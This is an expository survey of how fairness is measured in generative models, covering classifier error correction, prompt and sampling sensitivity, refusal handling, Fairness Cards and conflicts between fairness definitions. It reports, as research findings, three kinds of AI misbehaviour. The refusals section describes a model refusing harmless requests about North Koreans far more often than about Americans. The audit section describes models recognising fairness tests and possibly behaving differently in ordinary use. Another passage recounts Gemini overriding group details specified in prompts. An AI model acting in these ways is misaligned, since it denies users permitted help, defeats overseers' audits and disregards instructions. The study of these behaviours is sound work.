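The estimates also contain errors that matter for small gaps. By definition, overall recall is a weighted average of the groups' recalls, so it must lie between them. Yet one retrained face model had an estimated recall of 91.2% overall, 86.6% for men and 86.4% for women. Differences of a point or less between methods are therefore weak evidence. Vérine and colleagues used a newer estimate, designed to ignore stray points, and averaged it over ten runs. Räisä and co-authors left this method out of their tests because it was too slow, so its performance on them is unknown.

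### Equalized generative treatment

Since correct shares are not enough, Vérine and colleagues propose a definition that compares quality directly. A model satisfies equalized generative treatment if

|D_f(Pₐ‖Qₐ) − D_f(P_b‖Q_b)| ≤ δ, for every pair of groups a and b,

where δ is again a tolerance that the evaluator chooses. The definition doesn't mention shares, so a model could satisfy it while drawing one woman for every 99 men. It supplements equalized or matching generative odds and can't replace them.

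A second theorem shows how meeting the definition can increase overall divergence. Suppose the lowest divergence that any model of a given type can achieve is 0.05 for men and 0.20 for women. If the groups are equally common, combining the best version of each, if that were possible, would give an overall divergence of 0.125. Under equal treatment with δ = 0, the men's divergence has to equal the women's, so the overall divergence can't fall below 0.20. In general, a model with the right shares that satisfies the definition has an overall divergence of at least the lowest achievable divergence for the hardest group, minus δ.

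The only way to get a better model under this constraint is to improve the hardest group. This leads Vérine and colleagues to train on the worst-off group, which in symbols means solving

min over Q of [max over a of D_f(Pₐ‖Qₐ)].

They considered adding a penalty for the gap itself, but f-divergences are hard to calculate during training. The usual approximations work for making a divergence smaller or larger, but not both, as a penalty on the gap would require.

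The program calculates each group's training loss (the model's error on the training task) on a small batch of examples. It keeps a running average for each group, so one unusual batch doesn't determine the result, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss of the group with the highest average. For the face models, it chooses the worst-off group separately at each level of noise, because a model may do worse on women's faces when removing heavy noise and worse on men's when removing light noise.

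### Gains and costs

The table shows the results for faces, with gender shares that match the data. "Gender as input" means the model receives the gender it should draw. "Reweighted" means underrepresented groups count for more in training, which is meant to correct shares. The combined gap is the difference between the groups' sums of precision and recall.

| Model and training | Precision, men / women | Recall, men / women | Combined gap |
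|---|---|---|---|
| VP, original | 95.2 / 97.2 | 91.7 / 87.5 | 2.2 |
| VP, gender as input | 96.8 / 98.4 | 91.5 / 84.7 | 5.2 |
| VP, reweighted | 94.9 / 96.7 | 92.2 / 89.8 | 0.6 |
| VP, worst-off group | 96.8 / 96.7 | 86.6 / 86.4 | 0.3 |
| VE, original | 95.9 / 98.0 | 87.8 / 83.4 | 2.3 |
| VE, worst-off group | 96.9 / 97.2 | 89.5 / 88.4 | 0.8 |

Training on the worst-off group reduced the combined gap the most for both VP and VE. Giving VP gender as an input nearly eliminated the difference in training loss, but the recall gap grew from 4.2 to 6.8 points. A developer who checks only the training loss could therefore mistake a model whose pictures have become less fair for an improvement.

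The combined gap can be misleading because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The original VP model was 2.0 points better for women in precision and 4.2 points better for men in recall, so its combined gap is 2.2. For text, Vérine and colleagues instead added the sizes of the two gaps, which gives the original Llama 3B model a combined gap of 40.43. It would be about 10 by the method they used for faces, so the text and face figures are not comparable.

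Gains on text were small. For Llama 3B, training on the worst-off group lowered the combined gap from 40.43 to 35.13. About three quarters of the improvement in the recall gap came from a fall in men's recall, while women's recall rose by only half a point. Specifying gender in the prompt did slightly better than training on the worst-off group for the smaller Llama model, as did reweighting for one version of Gemma. Both alternatives reduced the combined gap for all four language models, and for both face models when the shares matched the data. In the same tests, only training on the worst-off group also reduced the precision and recall gaps separately for every model. The evidence for preferring it is weak, however, because reweighting did the same except for a 0.1-point rise in the smaller Llama model's precision gap.

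### Levelling down

A model that produced static for every prompt would treat all groups equally. Political philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone, and many consider the possibility of this an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Equalized generative treatment is open to this objection because its definition only limits the differences between groups.

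In the VP model, recall fell from 91.7% to 86.6% for men and from 87.5% to 86.4% for women, and women's precision fell too. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a common measure of image quality for which lower is better, rose from 3.12 to 3.51 for men and from 2.78 to 3.27 for women. Vérine and colleagues acknowledge the drop in men's recall and describe such losses as a redistribution of errors across groups. That description is too generous here, because women, whose recall was lower to begin with, ended up worse off on all three measures. Reweighting left a slightly larger combined gap but raised recall for both groups while lowering precision by at most half a point, so both might reasonably prefer it.

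Levelling down is not inevitable. In the VE model, training on the worst-off group raised recall for both genders, although the Fréchet distances again got worse. The training objective never rewards making a group worse. If the lowest achievable divergences are 0.05 for men and 0.20 for women, those figures satisfy the objective, whereas strict equal treatment would require raising the men's divergence to 0.20.

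Equality can still matter for its own sake when outputs compete. If a magazine picks the sharpest of several generated portraits, a group with blurrier faces will appear in print less often, and making everyone else's portraits slightly less sharp would correct this. That change wouldn't help someone who wants a portrait of themselves. A developer should therefore report each group's quality before and after training as well as the gap, because readers can't tell from a gap of 0.3 points alone whether any group's quality improved.

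### A stereotyped target

All these measures except the Vendi score treat the target distribution as correct, even when it is biased. *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (2022) notes that many Wikipedia articles about women contain a lot about men, such as their husbands' careers, and that articles about actresses describe their looks more often. A generated biography of a chemist that dwells on her husband's job resembles the real ones, so it counts towards precision. If women were the worst-off group, training on that group would teach a model to imitate such articles more closely.

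The choice of real examples can even reverse a result. *DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) tested five image generators on everyday objects from different parts of the world. When the prompt named a region, images for Africa and West Asia had lower precision and coverage than images for Europe. Cars "in Africa" were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert-like settings, which were rare in the real photographs from GeoDE, a collection taken by residents of each region. Adding "in Africa" to a prompt generally made the images less realistic and less varied when measured against GeoDE.

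When the researchers instead compared the generated images with DollarStreet, a collection whose photographers had sought out poor and remote places, adding "in Africa" to the prompt improved the scores. Hall and colleagues suggest that DollarStreet contains more of the low-income settings that the generators' stereotyped images resemble. The same images of Africa can therefore score better or worse depending on which photos the evaluator treats as typical.

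## How labels, prompts, sampling and refusals change the result

The choice of reference photographs reversed the result for pictures of Africa, and other steps in an evaluation can do the same. To report that 20% of a model's portraits show women, an evaluator has to write a prompt, generate a sample, label the person in each picture, and decide how to handle refusals and unclear cases. Each of these decisions can change whether the same model passes or fails.

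### Correcting for labelling errors

Most evaluators label pictures with a classifier, whose errors shift the measured shares in a predictable way. Suppose a model draws nurses. Write p for the true share of women, a₀ for the probability that the classifier labels a woman correctly, and a₁ for the probability that it labels a man correctly. The measured share of women, m, consists of the women it labels correctly and the men it mistakes for women:

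m = a₀p + (1 − a₁)(1 − p).

If 90% of the nurses are women, a₀ is 0.95 and a₁ is 0.90, then m = 0.855 + 0.010 = 0.865. An evaluator who knows the two accuracies can solve for the true share:

p = (m + a₁ − 1) / (a₀ + a₁ − 1) = (0.865 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.90.

With these accuracies, the two kinds of mistake cancel out only when two thirds of the pictures show women. The measured share is too low when the true share is above two thirds and too high when it is below. A model that generates 50% women gets a measured share of 52.5%, while one that generates 47% gets about 50%. An evaluator who wants equal shares and doesn't correct for the mistakes would therefore wrongly prefer the second model.

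The correction also magnifies any sampling error in m by about 18%, because it divides by 0.85. If both accuracies were 60%, the error would grow fivefold. If the classifier were no better than chance, the denominator would be zero and no correction would be possible.

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested an assumption made by most evaluators of image generators, that an accurate classifier makes this correction unnecessary. They paid online workers to label about 9,000 faces from each of two face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. They ran classifiers on 30 batches of 400 pictures and compared the results with the workers' labels. Their method, CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement), averages the measured share over the batches, applies the formula above and adds a 95% confidence interval.

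| Generator and classifier | Women, by workers' labels | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2, VGG-16 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion ("an individual"), CLIP | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |

The error for ResNet-18, as a fraction of the true share, fell from 4.98% to 0.62%, although that classifier was already about 97% accurate. For Stable Diffusion, the average error over four prompts fell from 5.75% to 0.44%. With VGG-16, which was 86% accurate, a generator that produced nearly two thirds women looked almost balanced.

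Teo and colleagues point out that some published fairness gains are smaller than these errors. For example, Choi and co-authors reported a gain of 2.35% for gender with their reweighting method, and papers on two later methods reported further gains of less than 1%. Such gains may still be real, since the same classifier distorts the figures before and after. But a model can also appear to improve while moving away from equal shares, as in the comparison of 47% and 50%.

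Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds on it to correct scores from language models used as judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates the judge's two accuracies from a small set of answers with known labels. An auditor could correct the share of answers that a judge labels as stereotyped in the same way.

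With more than two groups, the evaluator needs to know how often the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that the expected measured counts equal the table of these rates, called a confusion matrix, multiplied by the true counts. Misclassification can distort the counts of small groups the most. Of the 100 doctors in the earlier example, 70 were white and 4 belonged to the "other" category. If the classifier puts 5% of the white doctors in "other" and makes no other mistakes, it adds 3.5 pictures to that category and nearly doubles it.

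In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) accounted for labelling errors in their statistical tests. They audited two sets of faces for gender, age and skin type. They accepted parity in 20 of 135 cases when the tests allowed for labelling errors, and in only 6 when the tests did not. The extra passes don't prove that the groups were balanced, because a test that allows for more error is also less likely to detect a real gap.

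### When accuracy varies from picture to picture

CLEAM measures the classifier's accuracy on real photographs and assumes that it also holds for generated ones. This was true for the faces in the CLEAM study, but in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy was much less stable. They generated 26,400 faces with two versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "Front photo of a happy Black woman". DeepFace, a widely used classifier, labelled gender correctly for 68.7% of the "happy" women's faces but only 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. For men's faces, its accuracy was at least 98.5%. A label counted as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt, so some of the errors may have occurred because the generator didn't draw a recognisable woman.

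Correcting for a classifier's errors achieves little if its accuracy was measured on a different kind of image. If half of a set of unhappy faces were women, DeepFace would label about 6.4% of the set as women, and an evaluator who applied its accuracy on happy faces would correct this only to 7.3%. It is safest to have people label a sample of the actual outputs for each kind of prompt and to estimate the accuracies from those labels.

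Some gaps are too large for labelling errors to explain. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) uses this argument to defend a finding about race in generated faces. Labelling errors could explain the finding only if the classifier mistook a large proportion of non-white faces for white ones, which is implausible for a classifier with a good record.

### What a label on an invented face means

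The person in a generated portrait doesn't exist and can't state their race or gender, so *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) treats every such label as an estimate of perceived identity. It compares each generated face with photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects identified their own race and gender, and assigns the face to the group it most resembles. Using self-identified groups gives the categories a better foundation, but each generated face's label still depends on a program's measure of resemblance.

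The "true" shares in the CLEAM study also come from how paid workers perceived the faces. Perception is arguably the right thing to measure for representational harm, since stereotypes spread through what viewers see. But perceptions vary, and viewers in Brazil may sort the same faces differently from viewers in the United States. An evaluator should therefore say who labelled the faces, and claim only that a certain share looked like women to those people.

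Labelling skin tone also takes judgement, though it seems easier to measure. *Bias at the End of the Score* notes that skin tone ignores features such as hair texture. Lafargue and colleagues used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify skin by its reaction to the sun. Their three annotators agreed so rarely on types III and IV that the researchers merged the two types. The annotators also sorted everyone into men and women, so the audit can't detect whether transgender or non-binary people are missing from the pictures, a limit the researchers regret.

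Classifiers sometimes return no usable label, and studies handle this differently. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, asks again if the classifier answers "unknown" and discards the picture if the classifier keeps failing. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) counts "Middle Eastern" and "Latino" as abstentions because classifiers often confuse these groups with others. In *Draw an Ugly Person* (2025), by contrast, the researchers labelled the pictures themselves and kept "undefined" gender and "uncertain" ethnicity as separate categories.

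Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 portraits as men, 20 as women and 20 as unknown. Discarding the unknowns puts women's share at 25%. If all the unknowns were men, it would be 20%, and if all were women, 40%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 25%, which assumes that the classifier fails equally often on men and women. Some of the 20 may also be androgynous people whom neither label fits, and discarding the unknowns would leave them out of the results even though the model depicted them.

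### One model, four kinds of prompt

Even with perfect labels, the result would depend on the prompt. In the study by Teo and colleagues, Stable Diffusion drew women in 54.8% of pictures for "A photo with the face of a person" but in only 22.6% when the prompt ended in "one person", a change few users would expect to matter.

Vladimirova and colleagues audited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, keeping the model fixed and changing only how they tested it. They used four prompt families, each of which asked for one kind of content in one format: a profile of a job applicant, a story, a bulleted account of an incident at work, or a memo from a human resources (HR) department. Each prompt named one of four occupations and described a man or woman who was Christian or Muslim. With five wordings, two sampling settings and five random seeds, this produced 3,200 texts. They counted a text as stereotyped if it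 contained any of 12 words, including "submissive", "aggressive" and "quiet".

| Prompt family | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% |
| Workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| HR memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Suppose an auditor flags a model whenever the rate for any group exceeds 5%. The highest group rates in the four families are 6.5%, 23%, 13% and 4%, so the auditor would flag the model after testing it with stories but clear it after testing it with HR memos. The group with the highest rate is Christian men in the applicant profiles and Muslim men in the other three families.

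This alarm goes off when the listed words are common, whether or not the groups differ. The largest gap between groups is 11.5 percentage points for incident reports and 9.5 for stories. The incident reports therefore matter most to an auditor concerned with unequal treatment, even though the stories contain more of the listed words.

Part of the high rate for stories probably comes from the word list, because "quiet" and "emotional" are ordinary words in fiction. A story about a teacher in a quiet classroom would count as stereotyped. The stories were also about 30% longer than the memos, but that can't account for a rate nearly six times as high. The list also misses stereotypes conveyed through plot, as Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge, so it undercounts stereotypes as well as overcounting them.

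Which group has the higher rate can depend on the occupation. In texts about nurses, the rate was 15% for Christian men and 5.5% for Muslim men, while in texts about chief executives it was 3% for Christian men and 12% for Muslim men. Sampling settings also affect the rate. At a higher temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, the rate for Muslim men rose from 17% to 29% in stories but fell from 18% to 8% in incident reports.

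### How much is chance

A rate of 4% is close to the 5% limit, so an auditor needs to know how far chance could move it. For a true share p and n independent outputs, the standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n] = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 100) ≈ 0.02.

With 100 outputs, a group with a true rate of 4% will often get a measured rate anywhere from 1% to 7%, and has about a 21% chance of exceeding the limit by luck. If the audit covers four such groups and uses the worst result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 61%. A group with a true rate of 7% would pass about 29% of the time. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point takes about 1,500 outputs per group, and more if answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

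A few texts could therefore have changed the verdict on the HR memos. The 4% for Muslim men is 8 texts out of 200, and three more would have set off the alarm. The repeated runs described at the start had only 32 texts per group, so the range in their worst-group rate, from 9.4% to 12.5%, is the difference between three stereotyped texts and four.

Vladimirova and colleagues also report that a Mistral chatbot's preference reversed at a higher temperature. They asked it to guess whether Philippe or Elena was the top manager, and gave it an irrelevant hint about birdwatching and travel. With one version of the hint, the chatbot chose Elena in 50% of answers and Philippe in 26% at a low temperature. At a higher temperature, it chose Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28%. Each percentage is based on 50 answers, so Philippe led by a single answer. This supports the claim that Elena's lead disappeared,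 but not that the chatbot came to favour Philippe.

### A result that held steady

Not every change in wording changes the result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models assessed job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. They rated each file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

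Rewording the instructions had no detectable effect on race gaps in hiring. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black and white names on the same applications, the shift was only 0.01. It had first appeared to be 0.32, enough to reverse one of the gaps, but that part of the test had attached Black and white names to different applications. Being listed first raised a candidate by about 0.11 places in the ranking, a small effect but at least as large as any effect of race or gender that they measured.

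These results are compatible with the Qwen audit. A reworded prompt still requests the same rating, whereas a new prompt family requests a different kind of text, and free text leaves more room for stereotypes than a number does. Finding no gap is also limited evidence of fairness, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. When the four candidates in a ranking had identical files, the models always declared a tie, and when asked to explain the request in their own words, they identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings that disguised the comparison by varying the quality of the files. They also planted artificial gaps in the data to check their method, which reliably found the larger ones.

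### Refusals

Many audits discard refusals before scoring, since "I can't assist with that" contains nothing to score. Suppose a model receives 100 harmless requests about each of two groups. It answers 90 requests about the first group, and 9 of those answers contain a stereotype. It answers 40 about the second group, and 4 of those contain a stereotype. The stereotype rate among answers is 10% for both groups, so the audit finds no difference, even though the model answers requests about the second group less than half as often.

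Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found such a gap in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They asked three models how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a particular mental health condition. Llama refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On a second set of prompts about what action to take, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. The other two models refused none. The gap may partly reflect caution about sanctions on North Korea, and the study can't show how common such gaps are.

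Adding the refusals back into seven ordinary bias tests, including word lists and language-model judges, didn't help Kashif and colleagues detect unequal refusals. Without refusals, one word list gave the North Korean answers 2.16 times the bias score of the American ones. Including refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, because a polite refusal contains no biased words, so the group that the model refused more often looked better treated than before. Another list showed a larger gap, but only because it contained the word "can" and the program split "can't" in two, which made refusals match the list. A judge that reads one answer at a time can't detect unequal refusals, however good its judgement, because that requires comparing the groups. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias score for the answers.

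Errors in counting refusals can also change the result. A filter that matched only straight apostrophes missed all twenty of Llama's refusals that had a curly apostrophe in "can't". This error alone reduced the ratio of refusal rates on the second set of prompts from 1.76 to 1.15.

A high refusal rate can also protect a group. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) studied requests that a model should refuse, such as one for an essay arguing that members of some group don't deserve good jobs. They inserted 41 groups into 800 templates and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, testing Gemini with two safety settings.

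| Attribute | Refused most | Refused least |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jews | Taoists |

The responses differed significantly between groups in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and attribute, all except gender in GPT-4o. For nationality in Llama, the chi-square statistic was 1,702, when 56 would have been enough for significance at the 5% level. The differences therefore aren't due to chance, but they may not be large. The tests also cover refusals, partial refusals and full compliance together. When two annotators checked 500 responses, the automatic labels scored 98% for refusals on a measure that combines precision and recall, but only about 55% for the other two types.

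Here the groups with low refusal rates are at a disadvantage, because the models more readily write abuse about them. For harmless requests, the groups with high refusal rates are at a disadvantage. Pooling both kinds of request produces a rate with no clear meaning and can show a gap where none exists. Suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 80 of 100 prompts about one group are toxic and 20 of 100 about another, the refusal rates are 73% and 22%. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) adjusts for the mix of prompts and finds that the mix had inflated some of the raw differences. After the adjustment, gaps of up to 1.16 percentage points remained for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 for Teuken, another language model. The paper also finds that merely mentioning a group can cause a model to refuse a harmless prompt.

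*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) points out that when a model answers nearly everything, its refusal rate is little help in judging how it treats people. Qwen, which refuses almost nothing, is an example.

### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a fairness claim about a generative model should publish a Fairness Card, a short standard record of how they tested the model. The evaluator identifies the model, its intended uses, the harms in question, the groups, and how each output or prompt was assigned to a group. The evaluator also lists the prompts and their wordings, the sampling settings, the seeds and the number of outputs, and states whether refusals were kept, dropped or scored separately. The card must name the classifier, judge or word list, and state and justify the pass mark. A company that releases a product must also report its safety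 filters, its attempts to reduce bias and their side effects, and its plans for monitoring.

Their card for Qwen sets a 5% limit for every prompt family, and the model fails because it exceeds that limit in three of the four. A reader who objects to including stories can see how the verdict would change without them.

Critics could object that a company might fill in the card, cite it as proof of good intentions and carry on as before. A standard form can also make contested choices, such as a list of racial categories, look objective. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardises disclosure and leaves the definition of fairness open, so that disagreements are visible.

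The reply deals well with false objectivity. Readers can object to "quiet" only because the Qwen audit published its word list. The published tables also expose a mistake in the paper, whose appendix gives a rate of 6.5% for Muslim women in the HR memos where the table gives 1%. The higher figure would have set off the alarm. The reply is weaker against box-ticking, because a company can test ten prompt families, publish an accurate card for the most flattering one and never mention the rest. Vladimirova and colleagues admit that evaluators can game the cards in this way. They recommend keeping the same prompt families from one version of a model to the next, and reporting the worst group's result with its uncertainty. Neither rule stops a company from choosing a flattering prompt family at the start. Preventing that would require an outside body that chooses the prompts or runs its own.

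They also say that a card can't settle which groups or harms matter, and that it doesn't measure what happens to people who are later refused a job or a loan. They add that cards help less with commercial systems that change without notice, since outsiders may be unable to repeat a test even when they know every setting. Cards would be less urgent, they say, if large studies found stable verdicts across prompts and scoring methods, and no systematic inequality in refusals. Vohra and Ravikiran's work is some evidence of stability for ratings and yes-or-no decisions, but the Qwen results are evidence against it for stories, memos and other free text.

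## Whether the measures can be satisfied together, and whether a general-purpose model can be fair

A Fairness Card can list several measures, but improving a model's result on one may worsen its result on another. Some of these conflicts follow from arithmetic, so a better model will not remove them. Others disappear when the evaluator applies each measure only to suitable prompts.

### Similar treatment and equal rates

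Suppose an employer marks a test from 0 to 100 and defines the distance between two applicants as the difference between their marks, divided by 100. In group 1, half the applicants scored 80 and half scored 60. In group 2, half scored 60 and half scored 40. The table shows each applicant's chance of an interview under three policies.

| Applicant | Follow the marks | Lottery | Adjust by group |
|---|---|---|---|
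| Group 1, scored 80 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Group 1, scored 60 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Group 2, scored 60 | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Group 2, scored 40 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Selection rates, group 1 / group 2 | 70% / 50% | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% |

Following the marks satisfies individual fairness, because no two applicants' chances differ by more than the distance between them, but it fails statistical parity because the groups' rates differ by 20 percentage points. Adjusting by group equalises the rates and still favours higher marks within each group, but it fails individual fairness because two applicants from different groups who both scored 60 have chances of 50% and 70%. The lottery satisfies both measures but ignores the marks.

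Dwork and colleagues used the earthmover distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, to work out how far apart the rates can be. It is the smallest average distance that the members of one group would have to move for their marks to match the other group's. Here everyone in group 1 would have to lose 20 marks, so the earthmover distance is 0.20. If the metric never exceeds 1 and treatment is compared by total variation, this distance is also the largest gap in selection rates that an individually fair system can have. Individual fairness therefore guarantees nearly equal rates only when the groups are close together under the metric. It never requires unequal rates, since the lottery satisfies it with equal ones. The conflict arises because the employer also wants the marks to count.

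For groups that are far apart, Dwork and her co-authors proposed "fair affirmative action". *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) explains that this keeps the similarity condition within each group and drops it between groups, as the third policy does. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves, under its assumptions, that when predictions don't already satisfy parity, the most accurate adjustment that achieves it breaks the similarity condition. This holds even if the evaluator multiplies the permitted difference by any constant. The third policy shows why a constant may not help. The two applicants who scored 60 are at distance zero, so the permitted difference between them stays zero.

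The same conflict can arise with chatbots. Suppose 60% of men's requests for project ideas mention electronics, compared with 30% of women's. A chatbot that ignores names and answers what each person wrote will pass a name-swap test, but it will suggest electronics projects to men twice as often. It could equalise the rates only by giving some people ideas they didn't ask for.

Group measures also conflict with one another. The classifier in the original hiring example satisfied equalized odds, with the same error rates in both groups. But 80% of the people it picked in group 1 were qualified (40 of 50), compared with 50% in group 2 (16 of 32), so an invitation was much weaker evidence that someone in group 2 was qualified. When the groups' qualification rates differ, equal error rates produce this gap in any useful classifier that sometimes picks an unqualified person. Anthis and colleagues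 cite proofs from 2016 and 2017 that several such measures can't be satisfied together in realistic populations, even approximately.

### Equal shares, real shares and specific prompts

A model can't draw each group equally often and also match a population in which the groups differ in size. Allowing a tolerance δ reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Women are 9% of US pilots. If w is women's share of the pilots a model draws, equalized generative odds requires |2w − 1| ≤ δ, and matching generative odds requires |w − 0.09| ≤ δ. Both can hold only if δ is at least about 0.27, and a model would then pass by drawing women in 36% of its pictures of pilots, which is far from both 50% and 9%. If 45% of real pilots were women, a tolerance of about 0.03 would be enough.

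Diversity can conflict with following the user's instructions. Suppose users request 100 portraits of pilots, with 40 specifying a man, 10 specifying a woman, and 50 leaving gender open. A model can follow every instruction and still produce equal numbers of men and women, but only by drawing women for 40 of the 50 open requests, or 80%. If 60 users had asked for a man, the model could produce equal numbers only by ignoring some of those requests, as Gemini did in 2024 when it varied people whose group the prompt had already determined. An evaluator can avoid this conflict by measuring diversity on open prompts and instruction-following on the rest.

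### Binns's reply

The computer scientist Reuben Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that the two kinds of fairness conflict less deeply than they appear to. He imagines an employer who corrects a model that favours men, and a rejected man who then complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. Binns argues that the complaint and the correction don't rest on rival principles, because the same person can want consistent decisions and also object to unjust inequality between groups. He thinks the measures appear to conflict because the people applying them haven't stated their moral and factual assumptions.

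Suppose group 2 scored 20 marks lower on the test above only because its members couldn't afford coaching, and a 60 in group 2 reflects the same ability as an 80 in group 1. On this argument, the employer should correct the metric by adding 20 marks to group 2's scores. The third policy then treats equally able people equally, so it satisfies both measures. If instead the marks are accurate and no injustice lies behind the gap, the case for equal rates is much weaker, so in either case only one of the two original complaints still holds.

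Binns's second argument concerns the idea that justice means judging each person as a unique individual. Even an individually fair model can't do this, because it still generalises about everyone with the same recorded features. Binns concludes that individual fairness is a special case of group fairness, with people grouped by those features.

This resolves much of the supposed conflict between the principles, but an employer still has to find out why the marks differ. The hardest case is a gap that is both real and unjust. If poor schools have left group 2 with less of a skill that the job requires today, the marks correctly measure current ability, but someone may still think the employer should help repair the injustice. Binns suggests considering the purpose of the decision and the source of the unfairness, but doesn't say how much weight to give each. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022)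 goes too far in claiming that Binns showed the two ideas to be the same, since two principles can be compatible without being identical.

Binns also writes about models that decide outcomes for people. The argument doesn't settle whether pictures of pilots should show groups in equal or real-world proportions, because the pictures don't affect whether the people shown get or lose jobs.

### Four arguments that a general-purpose model can't be fair

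A developer who settled these conflicts for one use would face them again in the next. Anthis and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose language model can't meet even one demanding measure of fairness across all its uses. Their four arguments for this differ a good deal in strength.

Fairness through unawareness means withholding the sensitive attribute from the model. A lender can do this by deleting the gender column from a table of applicants, but nobody can do the equivalent for a language model's training text, where signs of gender, nationality and class are everywhere. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without Portugal, the sentence no longer explains why the trip was easy. Models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from ordinary Reddit posts.

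Unawareness comes closest to being impossible, at least for a model that is still to be useful. But it is a poor definition of fairness. In the car insurance example, leaving race out of the formula caused the unfairness. Married couples who compared their Apple Card accounts found that the wives had much lower credit limits, and the bank replied that it didn't base decisions on gender. A developer who can't achieve unawareness therefore mainly loses a convenient defence against complaints of unfairness.

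The argument about producers concerns the people whose work a system uses. If someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, an evaluator can check whether it recommends comparable shops equally often. If the person asks how to roast coffee beans, the chatbot may answer from several websites and send no visitors to any of them. Every website then gets the same exposure, zero, and the Gini coefficient of exposure is undefined because its formula divides by zero. This shows that a measure can become useless, or in Anthis and colleagues' words "can be rendered obsolete", but not that fair treatment of producers is impossible. Anthis and colleagues propose counting the developer as another party that takes value from the producers, and an evaluator could then ask what the producers get in return.

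Their main argument is that fairness in one context doesn't carry over to others. They cite a proof by Lechner and co-authors (2021) that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population it might be applied to. Suppose a model selects every applicant with a degree and rejects the rest. In a city where half of each group has a degree, this model selects both groups at the same rate and so satisfies statistical parity. In a city where 60% of one group and 30% of the other have degrees, the same model has a disparate impact ratio of 0.5. Any fixed rule that selects some kinds of applicant and rejects others will violate statistical parity in some population. In the extreme case, one group contains only applicants the rule selects and the other only applicants it rejects, so the selection rates are 100% and 0%.

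The proof covers every possible population, but a real model is used with only some of them. A language model also doesn't have to apply a fixed rule, because the prompt can specify the city or task. Anthis and colleagues reply that the adjustment would have to be extremely precise. Gender should perhaps play no part in a loan decision, but it can matter in an email about a dispute at work, and pregnancy can be essential to a diagnosis. Removing gender from the model to make its lending fairer would damage its medical advice. The number of groups to check also grows quickly, since five attributes with four values each make 1,024 combinations. Anthis and colleagues call the necessary adjustments infeasible with current methods, so this part of their argument shows a serious difficulty but doesn't prove that fairness is impossible.

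Anthis and colleagues' remaining argument, which they credit to Dwork and Ilvento (2019), is that combining fair parts doesn't guarantee a fair whole. Suppose two screening tools each pass half of group 1 and half of group 2, so each satisfies statistical parity exactly, and an employer interviews only applicants who pass both. If the tools choose the same people in group 1 but opposite halves of group 2, half of group 1 gets interviews and nobody in group 2 does. Separate audits therefore can't guarantee a fair result, but an employer can test the two tools together. Combining models may also help, for example if one model checks another's answers for bias, although Anthis and colleagues warn that the checker could reinforce its own blind spots.

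Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't derive their claims mathematically, and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems. They also leave open how far a model can satisfy the existing measures, which is what most developers need to know. The "impossibility" in the title is therefore best read as a warning against certifying a model as fair in general. They still recommend testing models in particular uses, with help from the people affected. They want developers to share data on how people use the models, and researchers to use AI to extend the tests to more situations than people could examine by hand.

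### Do short tests predict bias in real use?

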